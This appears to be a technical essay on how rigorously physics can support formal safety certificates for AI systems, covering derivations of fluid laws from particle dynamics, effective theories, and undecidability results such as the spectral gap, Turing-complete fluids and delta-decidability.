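$$Z=\int\prod_{\text{links}}dU\;\exp\Big(-\frac{2N}{g^2}\sum_{P}\big(1-\tfrac1N\,\mathrm{Re}\,\mathrm{tr}\,U_P\big)\Big).$$

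$U_P$ is the product of the matrices around the smallest square $P$. The integrand is positive and at most 1, and the matrices range over a bounded set, so the integral is finite and nothing needs renormalizing.

A safety proof needs to describe how a system evolves in real time, and a lattice model can do that too. In 1975, John Kogut and Leonard Susskind replaced space with a grid but kept time continuous. On a finite grid their Hamiltonian $H$ is self-adjoint, so $e^{-iHt}$ gives a well-defined law $f$ for how the gluons evolve. A theorem about this lattice model can be fully rigorous without depending on OpenAI's proof or the mass gap.

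Computing anything with guaranteed accuracy is difficult. A grid with 64 points in each of four directions has about 67 million links, and for gluons each link carries eight numbers, so $Z$ is an integral over more than 500 million variables. Monte Carlo sampling estimates such integrals well, and as Newsroom America notes, it has given a quantitative understanding of the proton's mass from first principles. But its statistical error bars are valid only if the sample is large enough to be representative, which nobody has proved for simulations of this size. A sampled value also isn't an enclosure, and a theorem that the continuum limit exists doesn't give the error at any particular spacing. A certificate can therefore use a lattice result as it would a measurement, with an uncertainty that people have agreed to accept.

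### What an effective theory can support

An effective theory describes physics below a stated energy $M$ and represents the effects of everything above it as a list of small corrections. If the first omitted correction is proportional to $(E/M)^2$, leaving it out causes a relative error of about that size at energy $E$. Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of radioactive decay is an example. It fails at around 80 billion electronvolts, the mass of the particle that carries the weak force. A typical decay releases about a million electronvolts, so the error from the omitted correction is on the order of one part in ten billion.

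Gravity fits the same pattern. General relativity, treated as a quantum field theory, needs new constants at each higher order of accuracy, so it has no predictive continuum limit by the usual methods. It still works well as an effective theory. In 2003, three physicists calculated the leading quantum correction to Newton's law, which changes the force by a few parts in $10^{70}$ at a distance of one metre. A certificate can ignore this correction, but the justification is a calculation in perturbation theory, not a theorem about the true theory of gravity.

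For atoms and light, an effective theory can be fully rigorous. It treats electrons as Schrödinger's equation does and includes only photons below a chosen energy. Mathematicians have proved that its Hamiltonian is self-adjoint. In 2001, Marcel Griesemer, Elliott Lieb and Michael Loss proved that atoms in this theory have a state of lowest energy, however strongly they interact with light. So matter and ordinary light can have a well-defined law even if QED has no continuum limit. The safety specification would then have to restrict the system to energies below the chosen one.

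Theorems do not bound the effect of what such a model leaves out, so the certificate needs a margin based on experiment. For hydrogen the margin can be tiny, because the Lamb shift, the best-known effect of QED on its energy levels, is about three parts in ten million of the atom's binding energy. For heavy elements it can be huge, because the inner electrons move at a large fraction of the speed of light. Rajeev Ahuja and colleagues calculated in 2011 that relativistic effects produce about 1.7 to 1.8 of the 2.1 volts in a lead–acid battery cell. A certificate for such a battery, derived correctly from the nonrelativistic Schrödinger equation, would miss most of the voltage.

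## Theorems that derive large-scale laws from small-scale ones

Engineers calculate with laws about pressure, heat and strength rather than with electrons, and a certificate for a boiler or a bridge would use the same laws. A Level 4 world model needs a proof that these laws follow from the physics of particles to within a known error. Mathematicians have completed one long derivation of this kind, for very thin gases, and it took 125 years.

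The sixth of the 23 problems David Hilbert posed in 1900 called for axioms for physics. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) recount in *Hilbert's sixth problem* that he later specified two concrete questions. One was about the foundations of probability, which Andrei Kolmogorov settled in the 1930s. The other was to derive large-scale laws from small-scale ones by working out the limits that lead "from the atomistic view to the laws of motion of continua", starting from Ludwig Boltzmann's theory of gases.

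### From colliding spheres to the Boltzmann equation

The simplest model of a gas has $N$ hard spheres of diameter $\varepsilon$ in a box of side 1. Each sphere flies in a straight line until it touches another. If their velocities are $v$ and $v_1$, and $\omega$ is the direction of the line between their centres, the collision changes the velocities to

$$v' = v-\big((v-v_1)\cdot\omega\big)\,\omega,\qquad v_1' = v_1+\big((v-v_1)\cdot\omega\big)\,\omega.$$

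The spheres swap the parts of their velocities that point along this line and keep the rest.

Nobody can follow $10^{25}$ spheres, so in 1872 Boltzmann described the gas by a density $f(t,x,v)$, the share of spheres near position $x$ with velocity near $v$ at time $t$. His equation is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t}+v\cdot\nabla_x f \;=\; \alpha\iint \big((v-v_1)\cdot\omega\big)_+\,\big(f'f_1'-f f_1\big)\,d\omega\,dv_1 .$$

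The left side describes free flight, and the right side describes the effect of collisions. The term $f'f_1'$ adds the spheres that have velocity $v$ after a collision, and $ff_1$ removes those that had velocity $v$ before one. Here $f_1$, $f'$ and $f_1'$ are the densities at velocities $v_1$, $v'$ and $v_1'$, and the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. The rate of collisions is set by $\alpha = N\varepsilon^2$.

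The product $ff_1$ relies on the strong assumption that two spheres about to collide are independent. Only then is the chance of finding them both the product of their separate chances. But each collision makes the two spheres dependent on each other, so the product is wrong if they meet again, directly or through a chain of other spheres. Deriving Boltzmann's equation therefore requires proving that such repeat encounters have a negligible effect.

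In the middle of the twentieth century, Harold Grad identified the limit in which this could be true. The number of spheres $N$ goes to infinity and their diameter $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, while $N\varepsilon^2$ stays fixed, so each sphere still collides about the same number of times per second. Dividing the diameter by 10 multiplies the number of spheres by 100, and the share of the box they fill falls by a factor of 10. In the limit, that share goes to zero.

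**Lanford's theorem.** In 1975, Oscar Lanford proved that the spheres follow Boltzmann's equation in this limit for a short time. He wrote the density as a sum over the number of collisions and bounded the term with $n$ collisions by roughly $(t/t_0)^n$. This bound guarantees that the sum converges only for $t < t_0$. The bound adds the sizes of gains and losses that largely cancel, so $t_0$ is very small. Gallagher, Saint-Raymond and Texier's *From Newton to Boltzmann* (2012), which reworked the proof and extended it to short-range forces, puts the time at a fraction of the average wait for a first collision. In ordinary air, that wait is about a seventh of a nanosecond.

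**The long-time theorem.** Nearly fifty years later, Deng, Hani and Ma (2024) removed this restriction in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, for a gas in infinite space. Their 2025 paper extended the result to a periodic box. Suppose that Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution $f$ up to some time $T$, and let $f_\varepsilon$ be the actual density of the spheres. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, then at every time up to $T$

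$$\iint |f_\varepsilon-f|\;dx\,dv \;\le\; \varepsilon^{\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is a positive constant. They also proved that small groups of spheres remain almost independent throughout.

The proof divides time into short layers and keeps the full collision history only for spheres that have influenced one another. It represents each history as a diagram, called a molecule, with one node per collision. Repeat encounters form loops in the diagram, and loops are rare because they require the spheres to move in precisely the right directions. In a three-dimensional periodic box, for example, two spheres can collide twice in a row only if their relative velocity points almost exactly along one of a few special directions, which has a probability of order $\varepsilon^2$. But the number of possible diagrams grows very fast with the number of collisions. The main novelty is an algorithm that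 cuts every diagram into small pieces so that the rarity of the loops outweighs the number of diagrams.

Kenig (2026) wrote *On particles and waves* in honour of Yu Deng's Fields Medal, which recognized this work among other results. The 2025 paper needed a new algorithm because the spheres become more and more likely to meet again in a box, whereas in infinite space, as Kenig explains, they eventually drift apart and stop colliding.

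The theorem draws the spheres' starting positions and velocities at random, with the spheres independent except that they cannot overlap. This avoids starting states that badly violate Boltzmann's equation. For example, if a gas spread from one corner of a box to fill it and every velocity were then reversed, Newton's laws would bring every sphere back to the corner, while Boltzmann's equation would keep the gas spread out.

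Boltzmann's equation rules out the gas returning to the corner, which Newton's laws allow, so it isn't a sound abstraction for every starting state. A certificate based on it therefore cannot hold for every arrangement of molecules that fits the sensor readings. It has to treat the arrangement as random and count the chance of one for which the equation fails towards the tolerated probability of failure $\delta$.

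The theorem also assumes that Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution for the whole period. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (2026) points out that mathematicians can guarantee this for long times only in specific settings, such as a gas that starts close to equilibrium.

### From the Boltzmann equation to fluids

The second half of Hilbert's programme lets the collision rate $\alpha$ go to infinity. Frequent collisions quickly bring the velocities at each place close to a bell curve:

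$$f \;\approx\; \frac{\rho}{(2\pi T)^{3/2}}\;e^{-|v-u|^2/(2T)} .$$

Only the density $\rho$, the average velocity $u$ and the temperature $T$ can then vary from place to place, and fluid equations describe how they change. Mathematicians had already derived several fluid equations from Boltzmann's in this way. They could not start from Newton's laws, because the argument works only if Boltzmann's equation holds over more and more collisions per sphere, and Lanford's theorem proves this for less than one.

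Deng, Hani and Ma used the long-time theorem to join the two halves of the derivation. This gave them the compressible Euler equations, which omit viscosity, and the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations together with an equation for heat. The derivations hold only while the fluid equations have a smooth solution, so they stop applying if a shock wave or a blow-up ends that smoothness. They also determine the viscosity and the heat conductivity from the collision rule, so neither has to be measured.

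The Navier–Stokes result applies to very slow flows. The flow speed scales inversely with the collision rate $\alpha$, so a velocity of 1 in the equation means $1/\alpha$ times the typical speed of a molecule. In a metre-wide box of ordinary air, $\alpha$ is about 3.4 million, so a velocity of 1 is roughly a tenth of a millimetre per second.

**Objections and follow-ups.** *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that the limit produces "a rescaled gas" and "not a true fluid", and that Hilbert's problem remains open for other densities. The objection is about scope, since Deng, Hani and Ma themselves limit their claim to a rarefied gas of hard spheres. That scope matters a great deal for safety proofs, because the theorem doesn't cover the water in the tank. Water molecules fill something like 40 percent of the space, while the molecules of air fill less than a thousandth.

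Another route, known as Morrey's programme, would derive the laws of fluids from those of particles without using Boltzmann's equation. It could in principle cover liquids, but according to Kenig it is more demanding, and progress so far has relied on extra assumptions such as artificial random forces on the particles.

Real molecules also aren't hard spheres. In *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (Deng, Jiang and Wu, 2026), the particles repel each other smoothly at short range. Three particles can then interact at once, and a few can collide any number of times in a short time. The proof treats each such cluster of collisions as a single "box" and leaves out most of what happens inside.

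A few weeks earlier, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that also allows attraction between particles. Deng, Jiang and Wu report that the proof works in three dimensions and gives no rate of convergence. It was part of a release covering 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that 42 percent of the problems came with a complete Lean certificate, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

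All these derivations start from Newton's laws. A certificate that started from Schrödinger's equation would also need a proof that molecules collide approximately like classical particles.

### Why a limit gives no error bound

A certificate needs the error for molecules of their actual size, which a limit theorem may not give. For example, $1/\log\log N$ goes to zero as $N$ grows, but it is still about 0.25 at $N = 10^{24}$ and doesn't fall to 0.1 until $N$ has more than nine thousand digits.

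The usefulness of the bound $\varepsilon^\theta$ depends on $\theta$. For a metre-wide box of air, $\varepsilon$ is about $3.7\times10^{-10}$. If $\theta$ were 1/2, the error would be at most 0.00002. If $\theta$ were 1/100, the bound would be 0.8, and two completely different gases differ by only 2 on the same scale. Deng, Hani and Ma state only that $\theta$ is positive and depends on the dimension.

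The bound also holds only when $\varepsilon$ is "small enough", and here the paper is more specific. It requires

$$\max(1,\alpha)\cdot\max(1,A)\cdot\max(1,T)\;\ll\;\big(\log|\log\varepsilon|\big)^{1/2},$$

where $A$ measures the size of the solution, and $\ll$ means that the left side is at most some small constant times the right. For the box of air, the left side is at least 3.4 million and the right side is about 1.8. Even if the unstated constant were 1, the molecules would need a diameter below $e^{-e^{10^{13}}}$ metres.

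So the theorem does not cover the air in an ordinary room, although Boltzmann's equation describes that air very well. Deng, Hani and Ma write that the condition seems hard to improve with their methods. Other methods may do better, as Lieb and Thirring's did for the stability of matter.

Some of the error is easy to calculate without the theorem. In the limit, the pressure is exactly $\rho T$, the ideal gas law. For hard spheres that fill a small share $\phi$ of the space, the pressure is about $1+4\phi$ times as high, which adds about 0.3 percent at the density of air. A certificate for a pressure vessel could easily allow for that if somebody had also bounded the remaining terms.

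### Heat and solids

OpenAI's October release means that any claim about a missing derivation now needs a date. For solids, the picture in 2025 was as follows.

**Fourier's law.** In 1822, Joseph Fourier proposed that heat flows from hot to cold at a rate proportional to the steepness of the temperature:

$$J=-\kappa\,\nabla T .$$

Deng, Hani and Ma derived this law for a thin gas near equilibrium as part of their result. It is much harder to explain in solids. The simplest model of a crystal is a chain of atoms joined by ideal springs, with one end hot and the other cold. Fourier's law implies that a chain twice as long carries half as much heat. But in 1967, Zoltan Rieder, Joel Lebowitz and Elliott Lieb proved that the heat flow in this chain doesn't fall with length, because vibrations pass through each other without scattering.

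So the law must depend on how real atoms differ from ideal springs. In 1982, Claude Kipnis, Carlo Marchioro and Errico Presutti proved Fourier's law for a chain in which neighbouring sites share out their energy at random instead of following the laws of motion. By 2025, nobody had derived the law for a realistic solid that obeys Newton's or Schrödinger's equation.

Deng and Hani's earlier work on waves may help. They proved that a large system of weakly interacting waves follows a kinetic equation similar to Boltzmann's, a result Kenig describes as crucial for the later theorem about spheres. Heat in an insulating crystal also travels as waves, and in 1929 Rudolf Peierls proposed an equation of the same type for it. But Deng and Hani's theorem about waves is for a different wave equation.

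**Crystals.** Anyone who relies on the stiffness of steel assumes that its atoms form a regular lattice. In 2006, Florian Theil proved that for certain forces between particles in a plane, the lowest-energy arrangement is a lattice of equilateral triangles. Results of this kind apply at absolute zero. At higher temperatures, the evidence comes from simulations, which have shown since 1957 that hard spheres freeze when they fill about half of the space. As of 2025, nobody had proved that hard spheres freeze.

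The friction law behind Painlevé's paradox, $F=\mu N$, works because rough surfaces touch only at their highest points, and the area of real contact grows roughly in proportion to the load. This physical explanation is not a proof, and it doesn't predict $\mu$. In 2004, Martin Dienwiebel and colleagues found that the friction of a graphite flake on graphite almost vanished when they rotated the flake out of alignment with the surface. The coefficient therefore depends on more than the material. A robot's certificate needs a measured range of $\mu$ for the actual surfaces, including when they are wet or dusty.

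**Fracture.** In 1921, Alan Griffith argued that a crack spreads when this releases more elastic energy than the new surfaces cost. For a crack of length $2a$ in a brittle plate, the breaking stress is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{2E\gamma}{\pi a}},$$

where $E$ is the stiffness and $\gamma$ is the energy per unit area of surface. With typical values for glass, a crack with $a$ equal to one micrometre gives a strength of about 200 megapascals, and one with $a$ equal to a millimetre gives about 7. A full derivation from atoms would therefore not tell an engineer when a window will break. The answer depends on its longest scratch, which somebody has to find by inspection.

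### Turbulence closures

The formulas that engineers use for turbulence have a different problem, because even their starting equation, Navier–Stokes, doesn't imply them. Engineers usually want only the average flow $U$. Averaging the Navier–Stokes equations gives

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial t}+(U\cdot\nabla)U=-\nabla P+\nu\,\Delta U-\nabla\cdot\langle u'\otimes u'\rangle ,$$

where $P$ is the average pressure and $u'$ is the difference between the actual velocity and the average. The equation is exact wherever the flow is smooth, but the last term is unknown. An equation for that term contains averages of three fluctuations multiplied together, the next equation contains averages of four, and the chain never ends.

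A closure ends the chain with a guess. The popular $k$–$\epsilon$ model treats turbulence as extra viscosity, equal to $0.09\,k^2/\epsilon$, where $k$ is the energy of the fluctuations and $\epsilon$ is the rate at which friction removes it. Engineers chose the 0.09 and four other constants to fit experiments. Two flows can have the same $U$, $k$ and $\epsilon$ but fluctuations in different directions, so no formula of this type can be exact for every flow, even with better proof techniques.

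There are exact inequalities, however. In 1992, Charles Doering and Peter Constantin considered a fluid between two plates a distance $h$ apart, one of which slides at speed $V$. They proved that, except at very low speeds, friction dissipates at most about $0.09\,V^3/h$ of energy per second per unit mass, averaged over a long time. (The match with the constant above is a coincidence.) The dissipation measured in experiments is much lower. But the bound has an explicit constant and needs no closure, so a certificate against overheating could use it directly.

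### Density functional theory

Chemists and materials scientists have a theorem that is exact and a method that isn't. Kato's theorem guarantees that a molecule has a lowest energy, but finding it for the ten electrons of water means searching through functions of 30 coordinates. In 1964, Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn showed that the electron density $n(x)$, a function of only three coordinates, is enough. In the form that Mel Levy and Elliott Lieb later gave it,

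$$E_0=\min_n\Big\{F[n]+\int V(x)\,n(x)\,d^3x\Big\},\qquad F[n]=\min_{\psi\to n}\;\langle\psi,(K+W)\psi\rangle .$$

Here $V$ is the attraction of the nuclei, $K$ is the kinetic energy of the electrons and $W$ is their mutual repulsion. The second minimum runs over all wave functions $\psi$ with density $n$. The functional $F$ is the same for every molecule and material.

The difficulty now lies in computing $F$, because its definition still involves a search over all those wave functions. Chemists calculate the easier parts of $F$ and approximate the rest with one of hundreds of formulas. The oldest treats the electrons near each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas of the same density. Around 2020, Mathieu Lewin, Lieb and Robert Seiringer proved that this approximation becomes exact when the density varies slowly enough. In a molecule the density varies quickly, and the formula overestimates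 the energy needed to split an oxygen molecule by about 45 percent. A widely used successor from 1996 still overestimates it by about 20 percent.

As with turbulence, inequalities are available. Lieb and Stephen Oxford proved in 1981 that the repulsion between electrons can fall below its classical value by at most $1.68\int n^{4/3}$, in atomic units. The bound holds for every molecule without taking a limit, and it contains no unknown constant. It is usually too loose to predict a reaction, but a proof can rely on it.

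### Which laws can serve as axioms

Some large-scale laws follow exactly from the laws for particles. The number of molecules in a region changes only when molecules cross its boundary, unless a chemical reaction makes or destroys some. This holds for five molecules as well as for $10^{30}$, without taking a limit. Conservation of energy and momentum is equally exact. The engineer's rule that the water in the tank changes by inflow minus outflow is mostly of this kind, but it also depends on the density of water, which comes from measurement. Warming the tank from 4 to 30 degrees would raise an 8.1-metre level by about 3.5 centimetres, so the certificate needs a margin for that too.

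For laws such as Fourier's, a world model can take a measured statement as an axiom if it includes the error bars and the conditions. For example, the axiom could be that the heat flow in a certain grade of copper is within 5 percent of $-\kappa\nabla T$ between 0 and 100 degrees. The kernel handles this the same way as a proved law, but the measurement could be wrong, so people have to include that chance in the allowance for model error. For an actual machine, such an axiom is more useful than a limit theorem with unknown constants.

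The error bars also keep the axioms consistent. If a world model contained both Schrödinger's equation and the uniform-gas formula as exact axioms, they would contradict each other, because they give different energies for the same oxygen molecule. A kernel would then accept a proof of any statement, including that every action is safe. A world model can therefore include an approximate formula only as a range wide enough to contain the true value.

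## Theorems about what no proof or computation can predict

Even if a world model has exactly one solution for every starting state, some questions about it can be impossible for any algorithm to answer. Mathematicians have proved this for waves, quantum materials, fluids and machines with digital controllers. Most of the proofs build a computer out of the physical system and then apply a theorem about computers. They also idealize the system, usually by making it infinitely large or infinitely precise, so each needs checking before anyone applies it to a real machine.

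### The halting problem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong. A problem like this, which no algorithm can answer correctly in every case, is called undecidable. Turing's theorem is about an idealized computer, now called a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape.

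Suppose that a physical system enters an unacceptable state exactly when a certain program halts. If every safe system of this kind had a safety proof, a computer could solve the halting problem by running the program while searching through all possible proofs, because one of the two would eventually succeed. So if the verifier accepts only true statements, some safe systems have no proof that it would accept. An AI system that needs a proof before it acts would have to leave those systems alone. This restriction makes the AI less useful but doesn't cause accidents, and the AI can look for a different action that does have a proof.

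### Waves with non-computable values

A number is computable if a program can calculate it to any requested accuracy. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards published an example of a wave that starts with a computable shape and later has a value that is not computable.

Their wave obeys $\partial^2u/\partial t^2=\Delta u$ in three-dimensional space, in units where the wave speed is 1. It starts at rest with shape $f$. If $f$ depends only on the distance $r$ from a centre, the value at the centre at time $t$ is

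$$u(0,t)=f(t)+t\,f'(t).$$

The slope $f'$ appears because a whole spherical shell of the wave arrives at the centre at once. A function can be computable even though its slope is not, and a simplified version of the construction uses this. Number all programs, run them side by side, and list those that halt in the order in which they do so. Let $a(k)$ be the number of the $k$th program on the list. Near $r=1$, let the starting shape be

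$$f(r)=\sum_{k\ge1}2^{-k-a(k)}\,\sin\!\big(2^k(r-1)\big).$$

The $k$th ripple is at most $2^{-k}$ high, so a computer can calculate $f$ as accurately as anyone likes by adding up enough ripples. But the slope of that ripple at $r=1$ is $2^{-a(k)}$, which gives

$$u(0,1)=\sum_{k\ge1}2^{-a(k)}.$$

The $n$th binary digit of this number is 1 exactly when program $n$ halts, so no program can calculate the number. The effect can extend beyond one point. *On Measurement and Computation* (2011) describes a 1997 theorem in which the solution is not computable near any point of a chosen region of space and time.

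In 2002, Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied that the result depends on what it means to know the starting wave. They proved that a computer can calculate the later wave if it receives the starting wave's slope as accurately as its height. It can also do so if the error in the starting data has little energy, which is a sensible measure for a wave. The error's energy depends on its slope and stays constant over time, as with Maxwell's equations. Pour-El and Richards's wave is not computable in this sense even at the start, because the non-computable number is already in its slope. The wave is also physically unrealistic. If $r$ is in metres, its 36th ripple has a wavelength smaller than an atom.

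In one dimension there is no focusing, and the wave's later shape does not depend on the slope of $f$. *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) finds that computing time still depends on how the starting wave is described. If a computer can quickly calculate the frequencies that make up the starting wave, it can quickly calculate those of the later wave too. But if it can quickly calculate only the starting wave's values, a later value may take far longer, unless a widely held conjecture about counting problems is false.

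A certificate can avoid non-computable waves, but it must still allow for focusing. By the formula, a spherical ripple one millimetre high, with a wavelength of one millimetre, can grow about 6,000-fold as it converges from a metre away. A sensor that limits only the starting wave's height therefore doesn't limit the height at the centre, so the certificate also needs a limit on the starting wave's slope.

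### The spectral gap

The spectral gap of a quantum material is the difference between its lowest energy and the next one up. It affects how the material behaves at low temperatures, and the mass gap of Yang–Mills theory is the same kind of quantity. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no algorithm can determine in general whether a material has a spectral gap.

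Their material is an infinite square grid of identical particles that interact only with their neighbours. For every whole number $n$, they construct an interaction with two possible outcomes. If a fixed universal Turing machine, which can run any program, halts on input $n$, the gap is at least 1. Otherwise there is no gap, and the possible energies form a continuous range. The construction works as follows:

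1. A row of particles stores a whole computation in its lowest-energy state, $\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\sum_t|t\rangle|\psi_t\rangle$, where $|\psi_t\rangle$ is the state of the computer at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps.
2. The digits of $n$ enter as an angle in the interaction between particles. The computation begins with a quantum algorithm that reads them off.
3. The halted state costs extra energy. For a single computation, this cost shrinks towards zero as the row gets longer.
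4. To keep the cost from vanishing, the grid also carries a pattern of tiles that contains squares of ever larger sizes. One edge of each square runs its own copy of the computation. If the program halts, the number of squares big enough to show it grows with the area of the grid, and so does the total cost.
5. A second material with no gap is coupled to the first in such a way that its continuous range of energies sits just above the lowest energy only if the program never halts.

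The theorem needs the infinite grid. A finite one has a finite list of energies, which a computer can calculate in principle. The result still matters for finite grids, despite the claim, mentioned in *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022), that this makes it meaningless. Even a 10 by 10 grid of two-state particles has a Hamiltonian with about $10^{30}$ rows, so physicists simulate small samples and extrapolate. This method fails for Cubitt and colleagues' models, in which a sample can appear to have no gap until it reaches some enormous size, where a gap of 1 suddenly opens. No algorithm can calculate that size in general. A certificate should therefore cover the actual size of the sample, with a proven bound on any extrapolation.

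The result may also depend on fine-tuning. Four researchers extended it to one-dimensional chains in 2020, but Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) proved in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* that an arbitrarily small change to that chain makes the spectral gap question decidable. The chain divides itself into segments, and each segment of length $w$ lowers the energy by an amount at most proportional to $2^{-2^w}$. Adding energy $\varepsilon$ at each boundary outweighs this reduction beyond a certain segment length, so only finitely many chain lengths need checking. Even for $\varepsilon=10^{-300}$, that segment length is at most ten particles. They do not know whether the two-dimensional result, which uses a much more rigid tile pattern, is equally fragile.

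These theorems treat the infinite material as a limit of finite samples with edges. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) studies the gap of the infinite material itself. It gives an algorithm that produces proven upper bounds as close to the true gap as desired, and it proves that no general algorithm can do the same with lower bounds. For many purposes the lower bound is the useful one, since only a lower bound can prove that a gap exists. Proving a gap in specific materials is still possible, because the theorem excludes only a method that works for all of them.

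### Fluids that compute

*Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (Cardona, Miranda and colleagues, 2020) constructs a steady fluid flow without viscosity that can carry out any computation. A particle drifting in the fluid enters a certain region if and only if a chosen program halts. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, no algorithm can predict in every case whether the particle will enter that region.

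The particle's position stores the computer's tape. If the tape contains the symbols $\dots s_{-2}\,s_{-1}\,s_0\,s_1\dots$, each 0 or 1, the particle crosses a disc at the point

$$x=\sum_{i\ge1}\frac{2\,s_{-i}}{3^i},\qquad y=\sum_{i\ge1}\frac{2\,s_{i-1}}{3^i}.$$

Each time the particle comes round, the flow performs one step of the computation. Moving one place along the tape multiplies one coordinate by 3 and divides the other by 3, up to a shift. Symbols far along the tape therefore depend on tiny distances. On a disc one metre wide, the 21st symbol in either direction changes the particle's position by 0.2 nanometres, about the size of an atom. Collisions with molecules push a real particle in water much further than that.

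The flow also needs a curved space whose geometry Cardona and colleagues chose to suit it. Viscosity would stop the computation, because it makes the speed decay like $Me^{-\nu t}$, where $M$ sets the starting speed and $\nu$ is the viscosity. Over all time, the particle then travels only as far as the ideal flow would carry it in a time $M/\nu$, so it can complete only a finite number of steps.

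Later constructions removed some of these restrictions. Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, found steady flows on which viscosity has no effect, so the computation can continue forever. These flows still need a specially constructed curved space. Earlier flows of this kind in ordinary flat space had infinite energy, which Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2024), in *Towards a Fluid computer*, acknowledge makes them non-physical. OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 includes flows in ordinary space and in a periodic box that obey the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force and can run any program. Xie (2026) notes in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of the release, that the result still requires exact positions rather than finite precision.

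### Controllers that switch

A hybrid system is a model that combines continuous motion with discrete decisions by a controller, such as a tank whose pump switches on at a set level. A reachability problem is to determine whether a system can ever get from its starting states to some region, for example an unacceptable one. This problem is undecidable for general hybrid systems.

No algorithm can always predict whether a controller with two idealised water tanks will flood the floor. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that a machine with two counters can run any program if it can add one to a counter, subtract one and check for zero. Each tank can serve as a counter, with a water level of $2^{-n}$ metres standing for the number $n$. The controller adds one by halving the level, subtracts one by doubling it, and checks for zero by testing whether the level is exactly one metre. If it floods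 the floor when, and only when, the program halts, predicting a flood means solving the halting problem. *Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator* (2012) traces the classic undecidability results to this encoding of every whole number in the interval from 0 to 1. Real tanks could not store large numbers this way, because the level for 10 is about one millimetre and the level for 33 is about the size of an atom.

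Noise destroys such a memory. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) models noise by letting each new state $x_{t+1}$ be anything within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the exact value $f(x_t)$. A safe system is robust if it stays safe for some positive $\varepsilon$, however small. For robust systems in a bounded region, reachability becomes decidable. One search simulates the system more and more accurately, looking for a path into the unacceptable region. Another divides the space into finer and finer grids of cells and checks whether any chain of cells leads there with the noise included. Each grid has finitely many cells, so each check ends, and if the system is robustly safe, some grid is fine enough to prove it.

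*Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (Blanc, 2023) informally describes undecidability as an artifact of a theory that assumes exactness. Proof systems can take advantage of this. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) gives a method that can prove every true robust statement that a hybrid system reaches a target, even with no limit on how long the system runs.

However, no algorithm can always tell whether a system is robust, so a search for a proof may run forever without anyone knowing whether it will succeed. The definition of robustness also matters. According to *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009), Thomas Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin proved that the main undecidability results still hold if the noise disturbs whole paths instead. Under their definition, a path counts only if all sufficiently similar paths count too, but the allowed difference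 between paths can be arbitrarily small.

*Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (2020) proves that reachability stays undecidable for some hybrid systems even with random delays, and that no algorithm can approximate the probability of reaching the target in every case. This matters for certificates that the probability of failure is small. But the results are for systems that can run for unlimited time, whereas a certificate covers a fixed period.

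### Deciding up to a tolerance

A theorem from 2012 covers a much wider range of questions. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, consider any statement built from computable functions, inequalities, "and", "or", "for all" and "there exists", as long as every variable has a bounded range. For the tank from the first section, with a constant inflow $q$ and a level $h$ that started at $h_0$, such a statement is

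$$\text{for all } h_0\in[7.9,\,8.1],\; q\in[2,3],\; t\in[0,1]:\quad 10-h(t)>0 .$$

Now choose a tolerance $\delta>0$. The strengthened statement replaces every "$>0$" by "$>\delta$" and every "$\ge0$" by "$\ge\delta$". Gao, Avigad and Clarke proved that an algorithm exists which always stops and correctly gives one of two answers:

- The original statement is true.
- The strengthened statement is false.

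If $\delta$ is 0.1 metres, the first answer means the tank never overflows. The second means that in some allowed case the water comes within 0.1 metres of the brim and may overflow. When both answers are correct, the algorithm may give either, so it can reject a tank that is only just safe, but it never approves one that overflows.

The proof turns the statement into one number, $\alpha$. It replaces "for all" and "and" by a minimum, and "there exists" and "or" by a maximum. For the tank, $\alpha$ is the smallest gap between the water and the brim, 1.9 metres. A computer can calculate $\alpha$ to any accuracy, but no algorithm can always tell whether such a number is exactly zero or very small. So the algorithm calculates $\alpha$ to within $\delta/4$ and compares the result with $\delta/2$. If the result is at least $\delta/2$, then $\alpha$ is at least $\delta/4$, and the original statement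 is true. Otherwise $\alpha$ is below $3\delta/4$, and the strengthened statement is false.

An example shows how the tolerance avoids the halting problem. Let $b=2^{-k}$ if a certain program halts at step $k$, and let $b=0$ if it never halts. Deciding whether $b>0$ means solving the halting problem. With $\delta=0.001$, the algorithm only needs to run the program for ten steps. If the program has not halted by then, $b$ is less than $\delta$, and the algorithm can give the second answer.

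The bounded ranges are also necessary. The statement "there is an $x$ with $bx=1$" is true exactly when the program halts. If $x$ has no upper limit, it can scale any positive $b$ up to 1, and the tolerance no longer helps. A certificate therefore has to limit time as well as the size of the system. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) applies the method to hybrid systems with such limits.

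The computation can still take a very long time. Gao and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for statements of the form "there exist values such that…" with functions like exponentials and sines. If the functions include solutions of differential equations that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, it is PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder. Known algorithms for both kinds of problem can take exponentially long in the worst case. For example, testing every combination of 100 values for each of ten variables requires $10^{20}$ tests.

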